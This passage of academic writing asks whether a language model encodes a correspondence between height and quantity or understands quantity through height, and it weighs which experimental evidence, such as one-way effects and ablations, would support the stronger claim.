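Most of these arguments do little to weaken the claim that a model encodes a correspondence. Murphy's account predicts one. A correspondence has no direction, so the symmetry of a cosine doesn't count against it, and it can exist in a system without a body. Circularity limits what we can infer about people from the correspondence, but the model would still encode it.

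They are much more serious for the claim that a model understands quantity through height. A matching arrangement gives that claim almost no support, because a model can represent two domains separately and still arrange them in the same way. A shared axis gives it a little more support, but the axis could be an abstract scale for increase. A one-way effect of height on quantity would be better evidence, especially if removing the model's representation of height also damaged its judgments of quantity and the effect extended to words the model had never seen.

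Whether the absence of a body rules out the stronger claim depends on how conceptual metaphor is defined. If a conceptual metaphor must come from the experience of the one who has it, no experiment on a text-only model could establish it. The claim remains possible if the metaphor only has to organize how a system handles the target domain, since it could then come from other people's writing. Even under this second definition, an intervention cannot show that a model "understands" quantity in terms of height. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. Here, a researcher could report that the model's judgments of quantity depend on its representation of height, which experiments can check.
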